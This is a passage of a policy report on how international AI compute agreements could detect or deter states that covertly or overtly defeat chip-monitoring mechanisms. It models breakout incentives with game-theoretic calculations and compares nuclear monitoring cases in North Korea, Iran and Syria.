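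A state can also continue training an existing model. If 70% of the necessary computation had already gone into a permitted model, the remaining 30% would take 27 days instead of 90, and a verification-only agreement would give 24 days of warning. The state might need even less computation, because much recent progress has come from post-training, the further training of a model after pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than its predecessor GPT-4.5. The draft treaty limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, and is the only proposal in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison with a strict numerical limit on it. But 10,000 H100s could reach that limit in seven hours.

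Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that define it, could remove *R* altogether. If a state steals the weights of a model that already has the forbidden capability, it only has to run the model. Under a verification-only agreement, the other parties would then have no warning from the chips. A rule-enforcing agreement would still help if it also blocked unapproved models from running, but the state would have to free only enough chips to run the model, not to train it.

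The table shows how the warning from an overt defeat changes with *R*, in days. As before, *L* is three days.

| Time to train | Verification-only, *E* = 0 | Rule-enforcing, *E* = 180 | Rule-enforcing after secret preparation, *E* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days (experiments and final run) | 177 | 357 | 207 |
| 90 days (original example) | 87 | 267 | 117 |
| 29 days (10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s) | 26 | 206 | 56 |
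| 2 days (about 50 times less computation) | 0 | 179 | 29 |
| 0 days (stolen weights) | 0 | 177 | 27 |

As training gets faster, the warning from a verification-only agreement shrinks toward zero, while a rule-enforcing agreement keeps the part that comes from *E*. The length of that part depends on how good the mechanisms are, and as of 2026 nobody has built mechanisms that would reliably delay a state for 30 days, let alone 180.

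### What "before any training begins" guarantees

An overt defeat warns the other parties before forbidden training begins only if *E* is longer than *L*. A rule-enforcing agreement meets this condition if its mechanisms hold for more than a few days. The other parties then have *E* − *L* days in which none of the silenced chips can do forbidden work. If the state uses each chip as soon as it is free, they have only until it frees enough chips to start training. A verification-only agreement guarantees no such period, because the state can start training the minute it stops the reports. The other parties may still get the alarm first if the state needs time to prepare its data or move its chips, but this depends on the state, not the mechanisms.

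Even with strong mechanisms, the guarantee covers only monitored chips that worked as intended until they stopped reporting. The state may already have trained part of a forbidden model on covertly compromised chips or at an undiscovered site. It may also have completed years of permitted work, including experiments and smaller models that shorten the forbidden training run. The other parties would know that those monitored chips had not yet contributed to a forbidden model, but they could not infer that the state was starting from nothing.

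## When would a state choose covert defeat over overt defeat?

An overt defeat can warn other governments only if a state that wants to break out chooses that option. The state could instead keep complying, defeat the chip mechanisms covertly, or leave lawfully under the agreement's exit clause.

| | Comply | Defeat covertly | Defeat overtly | Withdraw lawfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No forbidden work | Slow, usually with a fraction of the chips | Fast once the chips are free | Starts after a notice period of months |
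| Usable chips | All, for permitted work | Those it can compromise unnoticed | The whole fleet, minus any that tamper response destroys | The whole fleet, if the chips stop enforcing the rules |
| Deniability | Not needed | Good until someone finds proof | A few days at most | None |
| Punishment | None | Only after discovery | Likely, if the others are willing to act | Little or none, at least in law |
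| Specialists | Permitted research only | Hundreds, working in secret | Thousands | As many as it likes |

Keeping the defeat secret protects a state from punishment, but takes chips, people and time. The numbers of specialists for the two kinds of defeat come from Petrie and Aarne.

### Leaving under the exit clause

Draft AI treaties let a state leave after giving notice, but differ on how long it must wait. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would let a party leave six months after it declares that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends four months, which is shorter than the notice period in about 70% of the 86 international agreements it compares. Scher and colleagues ask for 12 months, during which the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable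 to build dangerous AI after it leaves. They hope this will reduce the need for protective action against that state.

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a lawful exit would not give a state the forbidden capability. Under the other two drafts, the state could pursue it, but its rivals would have months to prepare first. Withdrawal is therefore a poor choice for a state that wants a head start. It makes more sense for a state that objects to the agreement itself, perhaps because a country outside it is catching up, or for one that wants to use its notice of withdrawal to bargain for better terms. Even then, other states may dispute the exit, as the United Nations does with North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

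A rule-enforcing agreement adds a practical obstacle to withdrawal. The state's chips would keep blocking forbidden work after the notice period ended, unless the other parties signed an update that removed the restriction. They would have good reason not to sign. If the exit clause didn't require them to, the state could leave legally but would still have to defeat the mechanisms to do the forbidden work.

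### Aarne and Petrie's stability model

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to ask when states would keep to an agreement. Two equal powers have joined, and each can either cooperate or defect. If one defects and the other finds out, the other defects too and they race. The model has four terms:

- U(C) is the value to a state of continued cooperation. It serves as the unit, so U(C) = 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race, meaning a decisive technological advantage without a catastrophe. If U(W) = 2, a state values winning twice as much as cooperation.
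- P(doom) is the probability that the race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.
- P(W|D) is the probability that the first state to defect wins the race, if no catastrophe ends it.

Losing the race is worth 0, the same as a catastrophe. A state that defects therefore gets something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it wins. Cooperation holds if the expected value of defecting is less than the value of cooperating:

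U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

Dividing both sides by the first two factors gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still comply:

P(W|D) < 1 ÷ [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))].

With U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1.5 × 0.9), or about 0.74, so a state would expect to gain from defecting only if it rated its odds of winning at almost three to one or better.

Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 for U(W) as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity might put U(W) between 2 and 10, while one content with its present position would put it near 1. They based the 10% on a 2023 survey in which the median of 2,778 machine-learning researchers gave at least a 5% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reasoned that the risk would be higher without coordination.

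The threshold changes a good deal with other values:

| Value of winning, U(W) | P(doom) = 5% | P(doom) = 10% | P(doom) = 20% | P(doom) = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.93 | Always holds | Always holds |
| 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

In the bottom row, every threshold is below 0.5. A state that valued winning this highly would prefer racing to cooperation even if the race were evenly matched, so detecting its defection immediately would not deter it.

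In the table, "always holds" means the race is so dangerous that even certain victory would not be worth the risk. This happens when P(doom) exceeds 1 − 1 ÷ U(W). Aarne and Petrie give the condition as P(doom) > 1 ÷ U(W), which doesn't follow from their inequality. The two expressions are equal only when U(W) is 2. If U(W) were 4, an agreement would be completely stable at a risk just above 25% under their condition, but the inequality requires more than 75%.

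### Separate chances of winning for covert and overt defeat

In Aarne and Petrie's model, defecting always means violating the agreement covertly. This report extends their model by assigning separate chances of winning to covert and overt defeat under a verification-only agreement. It keeps their values for U(W) and P(doom), so a state's expected value from defecting is 1.35 times its chance of winning, and defection is worthwhile if that chance exceeds 0.74. The other numbers are illustrative assumptions.

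Suppose that a state that defeats its mechanisms overtly has a 50% chance of winning if the others respond in time and a 90% chance if they don't. If they respond in time with probability *a*, then

P(W|overt) = 0.5*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*) = 0.9 − 0.4*a*.

This exceeds 0.74 only if *a* is below about 40%. When a response is certain, an overt defeat is worth 1.35 × 0.5 = 0.68, well below the value of 1 for complying.

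A state that chooses a covert defeat completes its work unnoticed with probability *q*, and then wins with probability *v*. If the others discover it first, it drops the pretence and is in the same position as after an overt defeat. Its chance of winning is therefore

P(W|covert) = *qv* + (1 − *q*) × P(W|overt).

If *v* is 95% and the others are certain to respond to anything they discover, this comes to 0.5 + 0.45*q*, which exceeds 0.74 when *q* is above 53%. The next table applies this to the earlier example of a covert run that takes 30 months on a tenth of the state's chips.

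| Chance of discovery each month | Chance of finishing unnoticed | Chance of winning | Expected value (complying = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 83% | 1.12 |
| 2% | 55% | 75% | 1.01 |
| 5% | 21% | 60% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 4% | 52% | 0.70 |

Covert defeat is worthwhile only if the monthly risk of discovery is about 2% or less. It is still a better gamble than overt defeat in every row, because the state can always switch to overt defeat if other states discover it. In general, trying secrecy first is better whenever *v* is greater than P(W|overt). Overt defeat is better only if working in secret would make the state less likely to win.

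In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, solves a related game about a pause in AI development. Mutual compliance is worth 2.5 to a country, a breakout that nobody answers 3.2, and a race between the two countries 1.0. If the other side notices an advance and answers at once, the country that advanced gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, so it does better by complying. A secret advance is no better than compliance once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32%, compared with 47% in the extension above. An unanswered breakout is worth about 1.28 times as much as compliance in both games, but a race is worth less relative to compliance in Gan's, so a smaller chance of detection is enough to deter a secret advance.

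At Gan's threshold, a state is deterred in this sense even though 68% of secret attempts would succeed. If a government misjudged its rival's preferences, or faced a rival more willing to gamble, that rival could easily attempt a secret breakout and succeed.

### What makes a covert defeat attractive

A state that needs only a few chips gives up little by staying hidden. Better algorithms make this situation more common by reducing the computing power needed for a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect finding hidden chips to become unworkable first as the computing power needed falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to check.

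Covert defeat also becomes less attractive the longer it takes. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance that something makes the covert project worthless, such as a third country getting there first. Over 30 months, *v* falls from 95% to 73%, just below the threshold, so covert defeat would not be worthwhile even if nobody could ever discover it. A slow covert run therefore makes sense only for a state that expects its position to stay much the same for years.

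Fear of retaliation also pushes a state toward covert defeat. A penalty such as sanctions might reduce the state's payoff by 0.2 on the same scale if others find out and act. An overt violator who is certain of a response loses the full 0.2, while a covert violator with a 55% chance of finishing unnoticed loses only 0.09 on average. That smaller loss still makes covert defeat unprofitable, because it lowers the expected value from 1.01 to 0.92.

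Weak inspection and plausible excuses both raise *q*. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, points out that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether it came from cheating or a fault. If a state could pass off half of all discoveries as malfunctions, a monthly risk of 5% would effectively fall to 2.5%, and the value of a covert defeat would rise from 0.81 to 0.96. Cankaya wants the parties to learn beforehand which false alarms are typical, and to agree on steps of increasing disclosure that end in a firm finding of error or malice.

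The temptation to cheat secretly may also grow while everyone complies. In Gan's model, both countries stop improving their AI but continue to add computing power, so a secret programme launched later would go faster. In the example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen AI if it started when the pause began, but less than six months if it started two years later. Monitors would then have to be able to uncover violations at slightly more than twice the original rate, although neither side had visibly changed its position.

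### What makes an overt defeat attractive

A state is most likely to act openly if it needs its whole fleet. If a tenth of its chips could produce only a mediocre model, *v* might be 60%, and a covert defeat would not be worthwhile however well the state hid it. An overt defeat might not be worthwhile either. But if the state also thought the others had only a 30% chance of responding in time, its chance of winning openly would be 78%, and an overt defeat would be worth 1.05.

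A fast training run has a similar effect, since the others may not be able to respond before it ends. With enough chips, such as the million H100s in the earlier example, training could finish at about the time they confirmed the alarm, so how soon they could start responding would matter more than how they responded.

A state that expects to be exposed has no reason to hide. As *q* approaches zero, a covert defeat becomes a delayed overt one. For example, a state that knows a defector has already told its rivals about the project may as well use all its chips immediately.

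A state may also doubt that the other states would respond at all. Aarne and Petrie assume that the other side always joins the race after detecting a violation. Gan checks whether it would want to, and in the main example it does, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. In another of Gan's scenarios, an immediate race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading country would then rather wait than respond to a breakout, and its threat to respond becomes believable only after about six months of safety research during the pause. A high P(doom) therefore makes a state less willing to start a race, but it can also convince that state that nobody would race against it.

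A state that is far ahead could also leave the treaty openly and lawfully, since it might win even after giving its rivals notice. With an 80% chance of winning and no penalty for a breach, leaving would be worth 1.08, compared with 1 for cooperating. For an evenly matched state, it would be worth only 0.68. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues more generally that monitoring appeals to two rivals only if neither expects a small lead to become permanent. The other states could offer the leader concessions to stay. If these raised the value of cooperating to 1.2, the leader would need an 89% chance of winning before it preferred to leave. A risk of catastrophe above 17% would also keep it from leaving.

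### Preparing in secret and dashing in the open

A state can also prepare a method in secret and then use it openly on its whole fleet. Cankaya notes that attackers can test methods on replicas of the monitoring equipment and use only the methods that prove reliable.

This plan is particularly dangerous under a rule-enforcing agreement, because the other parties may have no way to free their own chips when the dash begins. Take the earlier example of five months of preparation with a 5% risk of discovery each month. The state has a 77% chance of getting through it unnoticed. If it then has an 85% chance of winning the dash, and a 50% chance if the others discover the preparation, its overall chance is

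0.77 × 0.85 + 0.23 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77.

The plan has an expected value of 1.04, which makes it worthwhile. With the same figures, neither of the two simpler plans is worthwhile. Staying covert for all 30 months has an expected value of 0.81, and an open defeat with no preparation has an expected value of 0.68 if both sides start from equal positions.

The result is fairly close, however. The plan is no longer worthwhile if the chance of winning the dash falls below 81%. The other parties could push it below that level by making the attack slower to apply or by responding faster.

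### How the design of the chips shifts the choice

Tamper evidence makes covert defeat less attractive by lowering *q*. If better seals and more frequent inspections raised the monthly chance of discovery from 2% to 5%, the value of the 30-month covert run would fall from 1.01 to 0.81. The value of an overt defeat would not change, because the state already expects the others to notice. CNAS considered tamper evidence potentially sufficient wherever people can occasionally inspect the chips, but that holds only for covert defeat.

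Covert defeat is also harder for the attacker than it looks. Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell: one that won't cheat if the probability of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds the expected gain. One failure is enough to expose a covert attacker, who therefore can't keep retrying as an open attacker can. Several imperfect checks can together deter such an attacker, at far lower cost than making every chip impossible to break.

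Stopping an overt defeat requires tamper response, which is of little use outside a rule-enforcing agreement. In the example of secret preparation, suppose tamper response destroyed enough chips to lower the chance of winning the dash from 85% to 75%. The plan's value would fall from 1.04 to 0.94, and the state would do better to comply. If the state defeated the mechanism without triggering the tamper sensors, perhaps through a software flaw, tamper response would make no difference.

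An agreement that blocks either overt or covert defeat may push a determined state towards the other. Strong tamper evidence without tamper response leaves overt defeat as easy as before, and the other parties may prefer this because they would at least learn of the breach quickly. Strong tamper response with rare inspections is worse for early warning, because it gives a state good reason to spend years looking for a covert way around the mechanism.

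### Blocking the updates that other states need

Rule-enforcing agreements carry a danger that verification-only agreements don't. If every major power must sign each change to the rules, none can impose new rules on the others. But a state with a secret bypass can also refuse to sign changes, keeping the others bound by rules it can evade.

Suppose one state finds a flaw that lets it bypass the restrictions on all its chips. When the other states discover this, they want to loosen the rules so that they can compete. The violator refuses to sign the change, which needs its signature, so the other states' chips keep blocking work that the violator's chips are already doing. The violator can also refuse to sign the next firmware version, in which case all the other states' chips lock down when the current version expires, including those doing ordinary commercial work.

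Allowing a smaller group to extend the current firmware would prevent the lockdown, but it is hard to decide how small the group should be. A majority rule works poorly with few signatories, because a majority of two is both of them, and with three, any two could threaten to shut down the third. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest having chips attest to their firmware version, and keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers its signatures, so that the state could not approve two conflicting versions. They leave the details of that device to further research.

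An extension prevents the violator from shutting down the other states' chips, but the existing rules still limit how those states can use their chips in the race. The other states would need the power to change the rules without the violator's consent. Aarne and Petrie consider giving a large majority this power, but expect major states to resist, because the rest could also use it to slow down a type of chip that one state relies on. The parties might instead restrict the power to cases of proven breach. They would then have to agree on who decides what counts as proof, and a false accusation could release everyone from the rules.

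In the stability model, a violator whose rivals remain bound might have a 90% chance of winning, which makes defection worth about 1.2. If the rivals could free their chips within weeks and this cut the violator's chance to 60%, defection would be worth 0.81. Aarne and Petrie think the mere possibility of being left so far behind could make a rule-enforcing agreement unacceptable to many important states. They judge a verification-only agreement likely to be more stable overall, unless breaking the rules for a few hours could bring a decisive advantage, which they did not find particularly plausible in April 2025.

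### Whether an open breach makes verification unnecessary

Petrie and Aarne leave open defiance out of their analysis of verification because "overt non-compliance would render verification systems unnecessary". This makes sense as advice on how strongly to protect the chips, since a state that has decided to stop reporting has no need to forge reports.

The claim is much weaker as a judgement of the system's value. A state that acts overtly accepts that others will notice, but it doesn't have to tell them. Without scheduled heartbeats, those others would have to learn of the breach from satellites, spies or the finished model. This matters in Aarne and Petrie's own model, because P(W|D) stays close to 0.5 only if the other side finds out quickly.

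To estimate roughly how much prompt notice matters, suppose that the violator's chance of winning starts at 50% and rises by 10 percentage points for each month in which its rivals don't respond. If they respond after three days, its chance is 51% and the breach is worth 0.69. If they respond after three months, its chance is 80% and the breach is worth 1.08. The violator breaks even if they respond after about two months and two weeks. In this example, verification prevents the open breach just by guaranteeing that rivals would learn of it early.

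Daley makes the same distinction in terms of arms control. If a system detects a forbidden run only after the model exists and someone has copied it, the system provides "information, not a warning". Daley therefore wants chips to attest continuously or during training, with a rapid procedure for challenging a suspect.

Open collapse may also be the more likely danger. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, a LessWrong post by a contributor to the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreed US-China slowdown, lists breakdown of the deal and covert projects as two major risks, and says breakdown seems to be the bigger and more underrated one. If so, a verification system that could only catch secret cheating would miss the bigger risk.

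### What the model leaves out

Both the original model and the extension have only two players. With three equal powers, the first to defect would start with about a one-in-three chance of winning instead of one in two, which makes defection less attractive. But the other two would also have to decide who responds, and each might wait for the other, so a violator could reasonably expect some delay.

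The model's outcomes are also too clear-cut. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would rather lose to a human rival than to an uncontrolled AI, but their model values both at 0. If losing to a rival were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.68, because defection would be a less desperate gamble. Covert and overt defeat may also carry different risks of catastrophe. Gan assumes a 20% risk if one country advances alone and 40% if both do, which makes an undetected breakout more attractive than it is with a single P(doom).

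In the model, any violation that the other parties detect ends the agreement. Real governments might forgive a small one, especially if the violator accepted more intrusive inspections for a while, as Aarne and Petrie suggest. They seem more likely to forgive a few compromised chips than a whole national fleet going silent, which gives a state another reason to start covertly and on a small scale.

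The model treats the payoffs as known, but no government can observe how much another values winning. Suppose the other parties believe that a state's U(W) is 1.5 when it is 2.5. They would expect the state to comply unless its chance of winning exceeded 74%. Its true threshold would be 44%, so it would prefer an evenly matched race to compliance, and the prompt detection they relied on would not deter it.

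Decisions within a state are also spread across many organizations. Daley notes that laboratories, cloud companies, chip makers and intelligence agencies, each with its own secrets and incentives, would carry out much of an agreement. An intelligence agency might look for a flaw as a precaution, without any decision to break out. A later leader who inherited a working bypass would then choose between complying and making a dash whose slowest and riskiest stage was already over.

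## What happened when states openly shut off nuclear monitoring?

The closest precedent for an overt defeat of chip mechanisms comes from nuclear monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear plants and installs cameras, meters and seals there to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. North Korea and Iran have both openly shut this equipment off. Iran and Syria have also built nuclear plants in secret, which allows a comparison with covert defeat.

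An IAEA seal shows that someone has opened a container, and a camera records what happens, but neither can keep a government out. The nuclear cases therefore resemble a verification-only agreement, with no equivalent of a chip that blocks forbidden work.

### North Korea, 2002 to 2009

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze its plutonium programme at Nyongbyon. In return, the United States promised to arrange for new power reactors and supplied heavy fuel oil. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site throughout, and 15 cameras monitored it around the clock. The most worrying item under seal was a pond holding about 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which North Korea could extract plutonium for bombs.

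North Korea's open break followed an accusation of secret cheating. Sigal's *DPRK (North Korea) Chronology for 2002* cites a Japanese newspaper report that in January 2002 South Korea gave the United States details of a covert North Korean uranium enrichment programme, based on information from a defector. Enriched uranium is a second route to a bomb, and monitoring of the freeze at Nyongbyon did not cover it. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, the United States announced on 16 October 2002 that North Korean officials had admitted to the programme earlier that month. North Korea later denied having made the admission. The IAEA twice asked North Korea for an explanation and got no reply. In November, the consortium building the power reactors suspended the oil deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea cited this when it announced the end of the freeze.

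This sequence matches the earlier model, in which a covert violator stops pretending to comply once others discover the violation. But the loss of the oil may have mattered as much as the exposure. Outsiders also took a long time to confirm the accusation. North Korea first showed foreign scientists an enrichment plant, with about 2,000 centrifuges, in November 2010. The plant was new, so it did not show how far the programme had got by 2002.

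The shutdown took less than two weeks, according to the dates in the IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002). In its letter of 12 December, North Korea asked the agency to remove its seals and cameras, and warned that it would otherwise act alone. On 21 December it cut most of the seals at the reactor, and the next day it cut those at the fuel pond. By 24 December it had done the same at the fuel fabrication plant and at the reprocessing plant, where it could separate plutonium from spent fuel. The IAEA recalled that inspectors watched North Korean staff cover the cameras and turn them to the wall. On 27 December, North Korea told the inspectors to leave, and the last two were due to go on 31 December.

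The other governments hardly needed to detect anything. They had nine days' notice, the IAEA (2002) announced the breach at the fuel pond on the day it happened, and North Korea said it would restart the reactor within one to two months. They also knew which material was involved. Senator Joseph Biden said North Korea could build four or five more weapons within months if it began reprocessing, the Southeast Missourian reported. The United States, then preparing for a possible war with Iraq, said it wanted a diplomatic solution.

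The formal response was slow. On 6 January 2003, the IAEA's Board of Governors called on North Korea to cooperate. North Korea then announced that its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty would take effect on 11 January. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea counted its 1993 notice, which it had suspended shortly before the three months were up. The treaty's members have never issued an agreed statement on whether the withdrawal is valid. The Board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 12 February, and on 9 April the Council expressed "concern". The Council did not impose sanctions until 14 October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test.

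The test came three years and nine months after North Korea cut the first seals. That gap overstates the warning time if the forbidden capability is a stock of separated plutonium, because North Korea said in 2003 that it had already reprocessed all 8,000 rods. It may also have had a finished bomb well before the test, since it declared in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons. Breakout from an AI agreement could likewise be counted as complete when a model is trained, when people can use it, or when it is publicly demonstrated.

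North Korea later shut out inspectors a second time. After a new agreement in February 2007, inspectors returned, confirmed that five facilities had shut down and put seals back on them. In September 2008, North Korea asked the IAEA to remove the seals from the reprocessing plant, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation. The inspectors left on 16 April, and North Korea carried out its second nuclear test 39 days later, on 25 May. The signal was much the same as in 2002 but gave far less warning, because North Korea already had plutonium and had tested a device.

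### Iran, 2021 to 2022

Iran at first shut off monitoring only partially and gradually. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having the material for a bomb. It gave the IAEA more monitoring equipment and wider access than the agency has under its ordinary agreement with Iran. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance a year later. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra monitoring measures.

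The June edition of the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) describes a temporary compromise between the two sides. The extra cameras and meters kept running, and IAEA staff serviced them every three months, but the recordings stayed in Iran under seal. If Iran returned to the deal, the agency could use them to reconstruct what had happened in the meantime. This resembles a treaty under which chips stop sending reports but keep signed logs for inspectors to read later.

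The compromise depended on the recordings surviving. In June 2021, an incident at a centrifuge-parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the monitoring equipment and destroyed data. The IAEA did not install new cameras there until December, and could not be certain that the workshop had produced nothing in the meantime.

According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's Board passed a resolution on 8 June 2022 against Iran, which had failed to give credible explanations for undeclared uranium at three locations. The same day, Iran told the agency that it would remove the equipment that went beyond its ordinary obligations. Over the next three days, IAEA inspectors themselves took down 27 cameras and two measuring devices and stored them in Iran under seal.

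Much of Iran's programme remained visible to inspectors. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (September 2022) reports that they still visited the enrichment plants regularly and could see that Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, not far below the 90% typical of weapons. They could no longer monitor the production of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. An AI treaty would have a comparable gap if the known data centres kept reporting but the chip factories did not. Inspectors could still check the chips they knew of, but could not tell how many others existed.

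Nobody doubted that Iran had acted deliberately, but no nuclear test followed, and the IAEA has not reported that Iran built a bomb. Iran seems to have used the shutdown to protest and to gain leverage in talks about the deal. For AI, this adds an uncertainty to the earlier calculation. Even if the other parties are sure that a mass silence is deliberate, they still have to judge whether the state is breaking out or bargaining.

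### Continuity of knowledge

The IAEA lost what is known as continuity of knowledge in Iran. Inspectors have it when they can use seals, recordings and accounts to trace material or equipment without a break from their last full check to the present. They don't have to remeasure the contents of a sealed store unless the seal is broken. If production went on unseen, remeasuring may not be enough, because inspectors can count only what the state shows them.

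The damage is easiest to see with centrifuges. Suppose that none break or leave the country. Then

most that could be hidden = number last verified + most the workshops could have made since − number declared now.

A state might have 5,000 verified centrifuges and workshops that can make up to 200 more a month (illustrative numbers). If it declares 5,500 after a 12-month gap in monitoring, it could be hiding up to 1,900 (5,000 + 2,400 − 5,500), or none. If it declares the same number after 24 months, it could be hiding up to 4,300. Putting the cameras back stops this uncertainty from growing but does not reduce it.

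In June 2022, the IAEA thought it might still recover from the loss of monitoring if it could reinstall its equipment within three to four weeks. According to The Iran Primer's *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi said the state of Iran's programme would be "anybody's guess" once the agency lost the cameras. The equipment was not reinstalled in time. By September, the IAEA wrote that it would need additional safeguards measures, all of Iran's records and proof that the stored recordings were complete and accurate. Even with all of these, it would struggle to confirm that Iran's declared centrifuges and heavy water matched the situation before February 2021.

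A state can also cause such a loss by destroying evidence. In May 1994, North Korea hastily unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that prevented the IAEA from reconstructing the fuel's history. The agency had wanted to know whether this was the reactor's first load, as North Korea claimed, or whether the country had removed an earlier one and extracted plutonium from it. In eight years of continuous monitoring after that, the IAEA could tell that the freeze was holding, but not whether there had been an earlier load. In September 2000, the IAEA estimated that checking North Korea's original declaration would take three to four years even if the country cooperated fully.

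### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July, Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

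Cooperation partly resumed and then collapsed again. Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and inspectors returned to many of the undamaged facilities, as Grossi told the Board that November (IAEA (2025)). On 20 November the Board demanded a full account of Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement void the same day. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, which stopped inspections again. They restarted in June, but only at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

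By then the IAEA had also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%. Grossi has warned that this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council*). The IAEA can no longer give the size, composition or location of the stockpile. Satellite images have shown regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but they cannot show what the vehicles carried.

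The governments still disagree about who caused the loss of monitoring. Iran says that the attacks made safe access "materially impossible", and that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect (Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026)). The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that Grossi sees no technical reason why inspectors could not return. Both arguments carry some weight. The bombing interrupted the inspections, but Iran has since refused access for well over a year and has not supplied the reports it owes on the damaged sites. Iran has also told the IAEA that normal inspections would conflict with its essential security considerations. A state under attack might make the same argument about chips that report their location, since an enemy could use those locations to choose targets.

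On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, almost 15 months after the first strikes. The UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had suspended were already back in force. Further action is unlikely because Russia and China, which can both veto it, opposed the referral (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)). Later that month, Iran's president said the country would accept verification only as part of a wider diplomatic agreement.

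In November, the IAEA still did not know the exact location of the plant Iran had declared 17 months earlier, or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

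### Two covert projects: Fordow and the Syrian reactor

Before any of its monitoring shutdowns, Iran had secretly built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, near the city of Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant in a letter dated 21 September 2009. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France accused Iran of having hidden it for years. US officials said intelligence agencies had been watching the site for several years, and that Iran disclosed the plant because it had learned that they knew.

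IAEA inspectors visited in October 2009. The agency's report the following month described a plant at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed. Iran said work had begun in 2007, but satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. The Board urged Iran to stop building, but Iran continued and began enriching uranium there in December 2011 under IAEA monitoring. The discovery came about two years before the plant produced anything, although exposure may have changed Iran's schedule.

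Syria got closer to finishing its reactor. According to US officials, it began building the reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001, with North Korean help and a design suited to making plutonium. American analysts had noticed the large building on satellite images but could not tell what it was for. In early 2007, Israel obtained the decisive evidence, photographs taken inside the building. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007. US officials later said the reactor had been nearly complete but Syria had not yet loaded its fuel.

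The IAEA knew nothing about it until the United States briefed the agency in April 2008. When inspectors visited that June, Syria had already cleared the ruins and put up a new building. In May 2011, almost four years after one government had enough evidence to act, the agency publicly concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor.

### The cases compared

| Case | Signal | Time to recognition | Response | Outcome |
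|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 2002 (overt) | Cut seals, covered cameras, expelled inspectors | Same day, after nine days' notice | Referral after 53 days, but UN sanctions only after the test | First nuclear test after three years and nine months |
| North Korea, 2009 (overt) | Expelled inspectors again | Immediate | New UN sanctions after the test | Second test after 39 days |
| Iran, 2021–22 (overt, partial) | Withheld recordings, then removed cameras | Immediate | Warnings and talks | No known bomb, but a lasting gap in the centrifuge record |
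| Iran, since June 2025 (overt, after attacks) | No access to bombed sites, no reports on uranium | Immediate, but with a disputed cause | UN sanctions restored, then referral after almost 15 months | Whereabouts of the uranium unknown in November 2026 |
| Fordow (covert) | Intelligence, then Iran's own letter | Years after construction began | Public exposure and inspection | Plant opened about two years later under inspection |
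| Syrian reactor (covert) | Photographs from inside the building | About six years after construction began | Israeli air strike about six months later | Destroyed before it ran |

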